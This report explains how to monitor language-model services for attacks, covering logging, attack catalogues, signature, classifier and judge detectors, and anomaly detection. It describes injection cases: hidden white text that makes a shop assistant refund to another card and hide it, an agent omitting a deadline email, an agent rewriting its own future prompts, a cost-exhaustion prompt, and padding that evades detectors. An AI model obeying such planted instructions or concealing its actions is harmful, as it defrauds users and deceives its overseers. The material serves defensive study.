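# Monitoring generative AI systems for attacks without an established baseline of malicious activity

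## What a monitor of a language-model service sees and what it lacks

Security monitoring means collecting and examining records of a running computer system to notice attacks and misuse. Companies have monitored their networks and servers for decades, and in the past few years many have also begun to run language-model services. A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply to whatever it reads. A language-model service is a product that passes text or other input to such a model, then returns the reply or acts on it. Examples include chatbots, AI search tools, and agents, in which the model can take actions through tools, such as sending email or changing records in a database.

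Companies that run language-model services would like to monitor them as they monitor their other systems, but nobody has a reliable account of how often attacks on these services happen, what the attacks look like or which succeed. Without that, it is hard to know what to look for in the records or how well a detector works.

### The service and its records

A language-model service usually involves two organisations, a provider that runs the model and a deployer that builds a product on it for its own users. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies, traces what each party controls. The provider controls the model, the infrastructure that runs it, and the interface that accepts requests and meters them for billing. The deployer controls the step that assembles the prompt from the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message,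 any documents the software has retrieved, and the results that tools have returned. Users control what they type, and outsiders control the web pages, files and emails that the software pulls in.

A provider handles requests from many products but may know little about what each one is for, while a deployer knows what its product is for but sees only its own traffic. If the model is closed, the deployer also has limited means of finding out what happened inside the provider's system. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this gap among the main obstacles to investigating incidents.

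The open-source project OpenTelemetry, which sets common formats for the records that software keeps of its own operation, has drafted a format for what a deployer can record about its use of a language model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provide fields for a conversation identifier, the model requested, the model that answered, and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and by which providers commonly bill). Other fields hold the retrieved documents and, for each tool call, the tool's name, arguments and result. *Living Off the LLM* (2025), a paper on how attackers may exploit models already installed on a victim's machines, adds user IDs and timestamps to the list. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also recommends logging where each piece of content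 came from, which actions a user approved, and what any safety detector reported.

Few deployers are likely to have all of this data unless they choose to collect it. By default, the OpenTelemetry conventions leave out instructions, inputs, outputs, tool arguments, tool results and retrieved documents. This is sensible because the text is bulky, it often contains personal data, and regulation may restrict who can store or read it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel agent program that books a flight correctly while its logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text. But a deployer that accepts the defaults keeps only data such as token counts and tool names, and loses the text that would contain an attack. For live services, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the content separately under stricter access controls and keeping only a reference to it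 in the main log.

### The attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the service, for example by telling a bank's assistant that it is now in debug mode and should print the last ten card numbers it processed. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in content the model will read. Zhang and colleagues describe a product-review page with a concealed line claiming the user has authorised a tip to the page's author, followed by an order to call the payment tool.

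A jailbreak is input a user gives a model that gets it to produce something its safety rules forbid, such as working malware. Jailbreaking is not sharply distinct from direct prompt injection. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) treats jailbreaking as one kind of direct prompting attack, distinguished by its aim.

Data extraction means getting a service to reveal information it holds or can reach, such as its system prompt, passages from its training data, or another customer's records. Stolen access means using someone else's account or credentials to run a model. Panther, a security vendor, describes intruders who check which models are available through a cloud platform, request access to them and then send prompts. In a cost-exhaustion attack, sometimes called "denial of wallet", the attacker sends input designed to consume as many tokens, searches or tool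 calls as possible. In one such prompt, the attacker requests ten tasks, ten sub-tasks for each and a web search for every sub-task, and tells the model to repeat the process until an impossible task appears.

Stolen access and cost exhaustion tend to show up in usage figures, and whoever pays the bill may notice them first. Injection, jailbreaks and much data extraction happen in the text, so usage figures may look normal during these attacks.

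### A shop's support assistant

An online shop might have a support assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds of up to £40 without staff approval. An email arrives asking when order 5512 will be delivered. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, is an instruction to refund the order to a different card and leave the refund out of the reply. The assistant reads the whole email, including the text a person wouldn't see. It looks up the order, refunds £38 to the new card and replies that the parcel is on its way.

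With every field switched on, the shop's records would look like this:

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The shop's standing instructions and the full email, with the white text | Whether the last sentence is a customer's request or a thief's |
| Retrieved documents | Order 5512 and the page on refund policy | Nothing unusual: most enquiries lead to both |
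| Tool calls | An order lookup, then a refund of £38 to a new card | Whether the buyer has changed cards |
| Output | A friendly note about delivery | That any refund took place |
| Account | The sender's address, and the assistant's own account as issuer of the refund | Who wrote the email |
| Token counts | Slightly more than for a typical email | Almost everything |
| Model version | The model requested and the model that answered | Whether another version would have ignored the instruction |

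With the default settings the shop would know that the assistant had called the refund tool, and roughly how long the email was.

Only some of the checks that Zhang and colleagues recommend would help here. They propose flagging outlying tool arguments, such as a very large sum passed to a payment tool that normally handles amounts under $1,000. A refund of £38 is well inside the shop's ordinary range. They also propose watching for imperative language in material that should be plain data. Such language is a strong signal in a weather service's output, but customers' emails to a support assistant routinely include requests like "Please refund me". Comparing the text a human would see with the text the model reads would catch the white lettering, but an attacker could avoid this check by writing the same request in black.

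### Two baselines

A monitor can compare a record with two things. One is a baseline of normal activity, a description of ordinary use against which unusual behaviour can stand out. The shop can start building one from its own logs, which show how many emails arrive on a weekday, what share end in a refund, and how often the refund goes to a new card.

The baseline of malicious activity is an evidence-based picture of how often attacks occur, what forms they take, who makes them and which succeed. No single company can observe much of it. In ordinary network security, it has accumulated over many years from investigations of real intrusions. It includes the techniques intruders used, indicators such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints they left behind, at least rough frequencies, and confirmed findings about whether data left the organization. Defenders can turn parts of this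 into shared tools. Snort, for example, checks network traffic against rules that anyone can write and share. *Living Off the LLM* calls for similar standard formats and crowdsourced rules for the abuse of language models. The network baseline is incomplete because it omits intruders whom nobody caught, but it gives defenders a starting point.

The lack of a counterpart for language models matters most when a deployer tries to judge a detector, which involves four quantities. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags. The base rate is the share of all activity that is an attack. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, depends on the other three.

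Suppose the shop receives 10,000 emails in a month and ten of them carry attacks, a base rate of one in a thousand. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% will flag nine of the attacks and about a hundred harmless emails. Its precision is about 8%, so roughly eleven in twelve alerts will be for harmless emails. If only one of the 10,000 emails were an attack, the same detector would have a precision of about 1%. The shop can estimate the false alarm rate from its own mail, provided attacks are rare in it, and can get some idea of precision by checking the alerts. To estimate the detection rate, it would need a fair sample of the attacks that arrive, including those the detector missed, and that sample is part of the missing baseline.

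### Why the second baseline is hard to build

To build such a baseline, someone has to collect suspicious messages, decide which are attacks, count them and find out which worked, and language models make each of these steps difficult.

Attacks on language-model services are written in ordinary language. NIST attributes many of these services' weaknesses to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel, and compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. But database commands have their own grammar, and programmers learned to keep them separate from what users type. According to Zhou and colleagues, nothing enforces the boundary between the developer's instructions, the user's input and outside content in a language model, because all three are tokens in a single sequence. Attackers do not need to leave marks that a simple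 filter can find, though some do, such as invisible characters or fake separators meant to make the model treat the rest of an email as new instructions.

The wording of a message is also not enough to tell whether it is an attack. "Ignore all previous instructions" occurs in attacks, but also in security courses, news articles about attacks, and emails from customers who forward a suspicious message to ask whether it really came from the shop. A request for a scene in which a character enters a locked room without the key may come from a novelist or from someone who wants to get through a locked door. Zhang and colleagues, who strongly advocate monitoring, concede that legitimate complex instructions may be indistinguishable from malicious ones. They also point to attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, in which each message is innocent by itself and only the whole exchange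 can be labelled as an attack.

Even a reader who understood every message perfectly would need to know what the deployer allows. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a tool for probing language models for weaknesses, states that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". For example, the shop may have no written rule on whether its assistant can send a refund to a card other than the one that paid, though perhaps staff have always done so for customers who have lost a card. Policies also differ between services. *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (Debar, Laskov and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop of security researchers, notes that the same general-purpose models serve everyone from children to professionals, with different security requirements for each group. Two companies that each report a hundred jailbreaks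 a month may therefore be counting different things.

Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, so the hidden sentence in the email might produce a refund on Monday and fail on Tuesday. A failed attempt in the log therefore does not show that the shop is safe from that attack. Someone would have to replay the email many times against the same system to estimate how often the attack succeeds.

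The monitored system may also change over time. Companies update models while they are in use, sometimes from one day to the next, and Derczynski and colleagues describe attackers adapting just as quickly. Deployers also give the assistant new tools or rewrite its instructions. Responding to an incident changes what is being measured too, since the remedies listed in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* include changing the prompts, retrieval filters, model version and tool permissions. This is one reason to log which model answered. Without that record, a fall in successful attacks could be due to better defences, a different model or attackers losing interest.

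The last obstacle is probably the most serious, because a successful attack may leave nothing for anyone to notice. The best evidence comes from a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier and since superseded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of its final reply. In one scenario, an email instructed the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from its summary, so the user saw an ordinary summary of the inbox. The organisers deliberately chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's legitimate work, as the shop's refund does.

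Success rates in the contest ranged from 0.5% of attempts for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Dziemian and colleagues caution that these rates do not estimate how often attacks happen or succeed in the world. Contestants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. The problem of concealment does carry over to the shop. Agents often keep a history of their tool calls, but the researchers consider these histories too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. The organisers could count successes because they had fixed the forbidden action in advance and written a program to check for it, but the shop has no such program for attacks it has not thought of. It records the £38 refund like any other, and the refund becomes part of its baseline of normal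 activity.

### What to do without it

People who defend these services disagree about how to proceed. Some would catalogue the attacks already known from research and incidents, and watch for those. Others would learn what normal use of a particular service looks like and flag departures from it, which requires no list of attacks. A third group would pay outsiders to find attacks before criminals do. A fourth expects detection to stay unreliable for some time and would rather spend the money on limiting what an undetected attack can do. For example, the shop might let its assistant issue refunds only to the card used for the purchase.

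A company can do all four at once, but with a limited budget it has to decide which to fund most. A catalogue is more useful if real attacks are common and resemble the ones researchers have written down. Learning normal use helps only if ordinary customers are predictable enough that unusual behavior suggests an attack. Both approaches need detectors that can catch unfamiliar attacks without raising more false alarms than the staff can handle. The case for paying outsiders to report flaws depends on whether criminals would use the same flaws, and the case for limiting damage depends on how much useful work an assistant can still do under tight restrictions. Much of the missing evidence may already exist in logs that the large providers have not shared.

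## The case for cataloguing known attacks and watching for them

Suppose the shop's staff discover the email with the white text and file it under refund fraud. A bank whose assistant was manipulated the same way logs a payment error, and a researcher who reproduces the attack calls it indirect prompt injection. Anyone adding up the year's reports would see three unrelated problems. If the bank then wrote a detection rule, the shop would have no reason to think it could use the rule.

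People who favour cataloguing attacks argue that defenders need names with agreed definitions before they can count attacks, compare notes or write detection rules. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

People working in ordinary computer security built much of their knowledge by agreeing on names for what intruders do. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a public catalogue of these actions called ATT&CK. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) explains its levels. A tactic is the intruder's goal, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, a sub-technique is a narrower variant, and a procedure is what a real intruder did, including the commands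 used. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part of ATT&CK that covers corporate systems now has 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques, 178 groups of attackers and 57 campaigns. It also has 1,770 analytics, which describe what to look for in which logs.

ATT&CK has no base rates either, but defenders find it very useful because attackers repeat themselves. In TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, a director at the data company Cribl recalls David Bianco's 2013 argument that the evidence defenders can share most easily, such as file fingerprints and internet addresses, is also the easiest for attackers to change, while their methods are much harder to change. The same might hold for attacks on language models. A thief can reword the email to the shop in seconds, but he still has to get the assistant to read it and issue a refund.

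Anyone can copy an attack from a paper or a blog post, so published attacks are the first ones available to people with little skill. The shop can test this week whether it would notice one of these attacks, even though it can't know how many to expect.

The comparison with ordinary security is weakest in the evidence behind the catalogues. MITRE (2026) described ATT&CK as grounded in real-world observations, while the catalogues for language models draw on incidents, demonstrations, research papers and expert opinion.

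### The main catalogues

ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for AI systems and is also divided into tactics and techniques. An entry has a number, a definition, suggested mitigations and links to case studies. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, more recently counted 170 techniques (probably including sub-techniques) and 57 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, with contributions from companies such as Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Verizon.

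Since September 2025, MITRE has also graded the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a test attack or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS, lists indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) as "demonstrated". Prompt injection as a whole is graded "realized".

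EC-Council calls all 57 case studies real-world, but at least one of those listed under indirect prompt injection is labelled "exercise". In it, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page containing instructions for OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands and use the accounts on its owner's machine. When OpenClaw read the page, it ran a script that added the researchers' instructions to its future system prompts. From then on, they could send it commands from a remote server.

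This is one of four OpenClaw cases that MITRE (2026) investigated, all carried out by researchers within the same ten days. MITRE suggests using maturity as a proxy for how likely an attack is in the real world, but this seems to read too much into the grade, which shows only whether someone has recorded at least one case. A technique that criminals use every day and one that a single attacker tried once would both be "realized", while a common attack that no victim had noticed would stay at "demonstrated".

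OWASP, a non-profit best known for its ranking of flaws in web applications, publishes one top ten for language-model applications and another for agents. Each entry describes a risk, gives example scenarios and suggests ways to prevent it. Volunteers from industry and research choose the entries, so the lists rest mainly on expert agreement. Prompt injection is first in the 2025 list for language-model applications, and "agent goal hijack" is first in the list for agents. CrowdStrike, a security vendor, cites prompt injection's ranking as a sign of how severe the problem is. The ranking suggests that experienced people would deal with prompt injection first, but the shop can't use it to estimate how often attacks will happen.

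NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, is closer to a textbook. A draft of the next edition came out on 9 November 2026 under a new number, SP 2400-102, and is open for comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes mitigations and includes a glossary. Its terms are consistent with the research literature, so it can include an attack that a paper has shown to work, even if no one has suffered it.

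CWE-1427 is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a MITRE catalogue of software flaws rather than attacks. It covers products that build prompts from outside text in such a way that the model cannot distinguish that text from the developer's instructions. The entry gives likely consequences, mitigations, short examples and links to published vulnerabilities in named products. These records are stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration because they concern software that people used. But a vulnerability record shows only that a product had the flaw, not that anyone exploited it.

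The shop's email would count as AML.T0051.001 in ATLAS, LLM01 in OWASP's list for applications, and probably ASI01, the goal-hijack entry in OWASP's list for agents. Translating between these labels is tedious but possible, and volunteers have begun to do it. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a personal project, groups all three under attacks that arrive in documents and files.

Catalogues that use the same words for different things are harder to deal with. NIST counts text that a user types as a kind of prompt injection. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for instructions that arrive through outside sources such as web pages, files and tool results. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) defines it as altering the model's behaviour so that the model carries out tasks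 it was not meant for. CrowdStrike has its own codes, one series for how the text arrives and another for how it gets the model to comply. A company that publishes a count of prompt injections therefore has to say whose definition it used.

### From a catalogue entry to an alert

A catalogue entry falls far short of a working detector, so the shop would have to work out most of the details itself. The monitoring advice in the ATLAS entry for indirect prompt injection is to keep logs, since they can help identify unsafe prompts. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defences that links attacks to the files, messages and other digital objects they touch. Its page on this technique, *Indirect*, lists no such objects yet and invites readers to contribute some. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* (2026) goes further, with recommended logs and a response playbook for suspected injection,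 but each takes up only about one of its 46 pages.

The shop might start by logging enough to tell whether text from outside led to an action that the customer hadn't asked for. It needs the full email, the source of each part of the prompt, the tool calls, and the card originally used to pay for the order, which is easy to forget because it's recorded in the order system and not in the assistant's logs. All of these records must share a conversation identifier, or nobody will be able to match the refund to the email.

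A signature is the quickest detector to build. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco writes signatures in YARA, a tool that malware analysts use to match files against patterns. A YARA rule can combine phrases and text patterns with conditions such as "and" and "or". The shop's rule might flag any email that hides the word "refund" or "card" in text of the same colour as its background.

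The shop should test the rule on last year's mail before switching it on. Many newsletters carry a hidden line of preview text, so a customer who replies to the shop's own "free refunds" promotion could set it off. Requiring a phrase like "different card" would remove most of these false alarms. But a signature works best against people who copy an attack word for word, and this one would miss a thief who wrote "the Visa ending 4471" instead.

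A classifier can catch more variants because it learns from examples. The shop has hardly any real attacks to train on, but it can use the catalogues to make some. Cisco's system takes a list of harmful aims and applies known attack techniques to each. If the shop listed 20 aims, such as redirecting a refund or obtaining another customer's address, disguised each in 15 ways, and wrote each version in five languages, it would have 1,500 attack emails. It would also need many ordinary emails. The classifier gives each new email a score, and the shop chooses the score that triggers an alert. If it allows one false alarm per thousand harmless emails, it will get about ten false alarms in a month with 10,000 emails. The 1,500 examples contain only disguises that somebody has already thought of, and classifiers often do worse on unfamiliar ones.

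The shop could also use a second language model as a judge. Before the refund goes through, the judge would receive the email, the refund policy and the proposed tool call, with a question such as "Did the customer ask for this refund, and does the policy allow it?" A delivery enquiry doesn't explain a refund to a new card, so the judge would probably spot the mismatch even if the instruction were in black text or in Portuguese. But the email could also mislead the judge, for example by saying "as agreed on the phone, please refund my new card". The shop could give the judge its phone records, or tell it to accept only what the records confirm. Each check adds cost and delay, and the judge may answer differently on different days.

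The judge depends much less on the catalogue than the other two detectors do, because it needs no list of phrases or disguises. The shop takes from the entry the idea that outside data can cause an action nobody requested, and turns it into a question about refunds.

The last step is to decide how to respond when a detector fires. If the hidden-text rule matches but the assistant only looks up an order, a note in the log may be enough. If the judge flags a problem and the refund is going to a new card, the system could hold the money until a member of staff has reviewed it. The Cribl director makes a similar point about ordinary intrusions. Looking up accounts is part of many attacks and also part of an administrator's job, but it becomes suspicious when password theft and movement to another machine soon follow.

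The alert should carry the ATLAS number, the email, the tool call and both cards. Staff should then record whether each alert was an attack, because those verdicts would be the shop's first confirmed cases. The shop should also attack its own system occasionally to check that the alert still works after a model update. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE and its partners have written scripts that carry out prompt injections against company chatbots, with a choice of model, and plan to release the code.

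### How Cisco turns reports into detections

Few shops could repeat this work for every new attack, so many will buy detection from a vendor. Swanda and colleagues describe how Cisco's system works. Every night it collects the past day's research preprints, security blogs, vulnerability records and reports from other vendors, and removes duplicates. It then gives each item a priority from 0 to 5:

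P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the attack techniques involved, M is the priority of the affected models, S is the credibility of the source, and E is how easy the attack is to implement. Suppose a well-regarded security company publishes the white-text trick with sample emails, and Cisco's system scores it T = 5, M = 4, S = 4 and E = 5, for a priority of 4.5. A preprint describes a subtler injection with no fixed wording, against the same models. This attack gets the same T and M but only 2 for S, because preprints have had no peer review, and 2 for E, so its priority is about 3.3.

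The score for ease includes whether a signature could catch the attack and whether examples or code are available for training a classifier, which have little to do with the attacker. This makes sense for a team that wants to release protection quickly, but it ranks attacks with recognisable wording above those that look like ordinary requests. Over time, the vendor's rules may come to cover the attacks that are easiest to describe.

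Items above a threshold go to an analyst. A language model drafts a report on how the attack works, what harm it could do and whether a signature would suit it. The analyst checks the draft against the source and looks for harmless text that might trigger a false alarm. If a signature is suitable, a person writes the rule, and the system runs it over all of Cisco's stored prompts to see which ones it would newly flag. The rule then goes through a test environment and out to customers in stages. Meanwhile, the team adds the technique to the program that generates training data for the classifiers.

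New classifiers take longer, from several days to weeks, because retraining can change their behaviour in unexpected ways. The new version first runs in "shadow mode", scoring customers' traffic without blocking anything. Cisco compares its flags with the old version's before moving customers over, and keeps the old version in case it has to go back.

This is how antivirus companies have worked for decades, and it answers the common complaint that catalogues are out of date by the time anyone uses them. Swanda and colleagues say that use by large customers has validated the system. However, they don't publish its detection rate, its false alarm rate or how long a new attack takes to become a released rule, so outsiders can't tell how well it works.

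The priorities also depend on evidence that defenders lack. Swanda and colleagues accept that nobody can predict which attacks will appear in real use, and they use the scores in place of that knowledge. They give indirect prompt injection a high priority partly because of how often attackers use it, but give no count. PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS, from the following year, still lists the same technique as "demonstrated". Cisco may have seen attacks among its customers that never reached MITRE, or the two organisations may differ on what counts as an attack.

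### An audit of the research catalogue

Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks wanted to catalogue the research literature and measure how much of it the standard public tests cover. They took 932 papers, published between early 2023 and the first half of 2026, from a database run by Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, read the papers and listed every specific attack on a deployed model, leaving out attacks on training. It found 6,366 mentions, which the researchers reduced to 2,521 distinct groups of attacks by merging duplicates and alternative names.

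The merging somewhat supports the case for shared names. One well-known attack, GCG, uses an automated search to find a string of odd characters that makes a model comply with a forbidden request. It appears under 29 different names across 376 papers.

The researchers filed the groups under 507 categories. For 106 of these, no paper in the collection mentioned a matching attack. The researchers added those categories, such as injection through a calendar invitation, from the wider security literature or their own reasoning. They then arranged all 507 in a grid, with a row for each attacker goal and a column for each kind of defence the attack gets round. In the table below, a tick marks each cell that at least one of three main benchmarks tests.

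| What the attacker wants | Direct instructions | Persuasion | Disguised text | Images and audio | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To bypass safety rules | 78 ✓ | 108 ✓ | 125 ✓ | 53 ✓ | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| To hijack the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 ✓ | 0 | 68 |
| To extract information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 ✓ | 13 | 35 |
| To disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |

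About three quarters of the categories concern bypassing safety rules. HarmBench tests whether models can be made to produce harmful output, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo test indirect injection against agents. Together, these three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 excluding two that HarmBench covers only in part. Three more benchmarks covered no additional cells.

The shop's email belongs in the cell with 45 categories, which both agent benchmarks test. No such benchmark covers attacks that run up the shop's bill. Published attacks have made models produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while still answering correctly, and have cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. The agent benchmarks would miss these attacks because they examine only what the model writes or does. Detecting them would require measuring tokens, delay and cost for each request.

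The figure of 6 in 24 depends on how one counts. If each category has equal weight, the benchmarks cover about 80% of them, because they concentrate on the areas that researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, arguing that the amount of research on an area doesn't show how dangerous it is. That is reasonable, but giving every cell equal weight doesn't reflect danger either, since some cells require access to the inside of the model, which an outsider attacking the shop wouldn't have.

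The table cell for indirect injections that extract information looks wrong, because the taxonomy has no categories there even though two benchmarks test whether such attacks work. Iyer and colleagues call this a gap in their collection and agree that such attacks make sense. The gap may come from how they sorted attacks that both use a tool and leak data.

A language model did 95% of the sorting, so such errors are hard to rule out. Experts checked 200 of its decisions and accepted 92%. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose the same cell for 80.5% of those attacks but the same category for only 63%. Two experts working separately picked the same category 70% of the time. In a check of 13 papers, Gemini had missed 9 of 85 attacks, all of them little known. This bias matters because people might use the catalogue to find neglected attacks.

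The papers are also all English preprints from one database, whose owner doesn't publish its criteria for inclusion. Iyer and colleagues found only 8 of another survey's 26 relevant papers in the database, although their taxonomy already covered the techniques in the other 18. The finding about benchmarks is more reliable than the counts, because people matched the benchmarks to the grid by reading their documentation. But it covers only public benchmarks, and companies may have better private tests.

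### Names without numbers

A company can use any of these catalogues as a checklist. For each technique, it can ask whether its logs would show an attack and whether anyone has tested its service against it. The shop might learn in an afternoon that its refund log doesn't show which card the customer paid with, and that nobody has tested the assistant with an email containing malicious instructions.

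Security teams often colour in a chart of ATT&CK techniques according to whether they have a rule for each, which can make their coverage look better than it is. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has developed a way to measure how deep and effective the detection behind such a chart is, according to CTID's *Blog Posts*. Even in ordinary security, *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* points out, existing rules cover only a fraction of the techniques and can't identify variants that nobody has modelled. A single box for indirect prompt injection would be especially misleading, because the shop could tick it with only a rule about white text.

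The number of categories for a type of attack does not show how often it happens. Iyer and colleagues have 377 categories for bypassing safety rules and 27 for disrupting a service because researchers have written more about the first. A shoe shop may be at greater risk from the second. The list is also probably incomplete. In papers from the first half of 2026, about a fifth of all attack mentions referred to attacks introduced in the same paper, up from 15% in the second half of 2024. A definition can stay correct for years while attackers change their wording, accounts and web addresses every week, so defenders need a separate supply of current indicators.

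Supporters of cataloguing can reply that these are mostly faults of catalogues built from research papers, and that catalogues of observed cases would supply some of the missing numbers. ATT&CK is moving in this direction. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, reports that the October 2026 version added prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents.

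Fixed, shared categories let Anthropic make comparisons between malicious accounts that it couldn't have made otherwise. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the company used ATT&CK techniques to classify the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that 67% had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share of accounts it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

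But these people were using Anthropic's models to attack someone else, so we can learn little from the figures about attacks on services like the shop's. The sample also included only people Anthropic had caught and whose accounts it had enough detail about. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques didn't show who was dangerous. Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK doesn't fully capture what makes attackers who use AI dangerous.

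Anthropic could make the count because it had detailed records of what the accounts had done. Counting attacks on deployed assistants in the same way would require the text of the emails, web pages and tool results the assistants read, which OpenTelemetry does not record by default.

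## The case for learning normal use and flagging departures from it

The shop can't know which attacks it will face next year, but it can learn a great deal from its own records about what its assistant usually does. People who favour anomaly detection, or flagging departures from that routine, argue that this is enough to begin with, because even a thief with a new trick wants the assistant to do something it doesn't normally do.

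Dorothy Denning, then at the research institute SRI International, set out this idea in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesized that exploiting a computer's weaknesses requires using it abnormally. For example, someone with a stolen password may log in at an odd hour and browse directories that the account's owner never opens.

### Profiles and deviation scores

In Denning's model, the computer writes a record whenever a user does something to a file, program or device. Software compares each record with a profile, which describes how that user normally behaves on some measure, such as logins per day. The simplest test is a fixed limit, such as ten wrong passwords in a minute. Another test keeps the average of past values and their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary), and scores each new value by its distance from the average:

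z = (new value − average) / standard deviation

Suppose the shop's assistant calls the model 1,000 times on an average day, with a standard deviation of 120. A day with 1,300 calls is 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the shop sets its threshold at 4 standard deviations, the alert will go off at 1,480 calls.

Denning pointed out that, whatever the pattern of the data, at most 1/d² of values can lie more than d standard deviations from the average. With a threshold of four standard deviations, at most one day in 16 would trigger an alert, which is a very weak guarantee. If daily calls followed a bell curve, the figure would be about one day in 16,000. Neither figure is much use to the shop, because it has sales and bank holidays. It would do better to check how often last year's calls would have triggered an alert.

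### Sommer and Paxson's objections

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors for computer networks, but few organisations relied on them. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) argues that the main reason is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding new kinds of things. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector learns only from ordinary examples and flags everything else, so those examples have to cover nearly every kind of ordinary behaviour. No collection of customer emails will ever be that complete, but a record of how the assistant uses its refund tool might come close, because the tool accepts only an order, an amount and a card.

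They also argued that mistakes do more harm in security than in most uses of machine learning. A bookseller that recommends the wrong novel loses almost nothing, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be very expensive. The harm varies between language-model services. The shop loses at most £40 on each refund it misses, so it can tolerate a less sensitive detector than a bank can, although false alarms would still delay honest customers' refunds.

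An alert shows that something is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is harmful. Sommer and Paxson call this the "semantic gap." Language models may have narrowed it a little, since a second model can read the flagged session and describe what happened. But the second model can't settle whether the activity is harmful if the operator's own policy leaves that question open.

Traffic on a single network varies enormously from hour to hour. The two researchers suggested averaging over longer periods to smooth it out, but averaging hides small attacks. For language models, even the long-run average may not have settled. LB.ua's *FT* (2026) reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks this is the best time for hackers to slip into companies' accounts unnoticed, because businesses are only starting to work out how much AI they will use.

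The last problem they raised was how to evaluate detectors. Network records contain private data, so companies rarely release them, and researchers test detectors on artificial traffic instead. Conversations with chatbots are at least as private, so detectors that monitor them probably face the same problem.

Sommer and Paxson thought the approach could work. They advised researchers to choose a narrow target and to be able to explain why their measurements would reveal the attack.

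### The available signals

The easiest signals to collect are the billing figures, meaning the number of requests and the cost for each key (the secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider). Location is almost as easy. If all the shop's calls come from one server in Leeds, a call from anywhere else is suspicious. But Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes thieves who replay stolen login sessions through proxy networks, which can make traffic appear to come from a plausible place.

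Prompt length is easy to measure, but an attacker can easily change it. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on labelled examples of hijacked and ordinary agents. One of the simplest relied mostly on the length of the text that tools returned to the agent. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the attacker's text, the detection rate of a closely related detector fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the padded attacks would still fool an agent.

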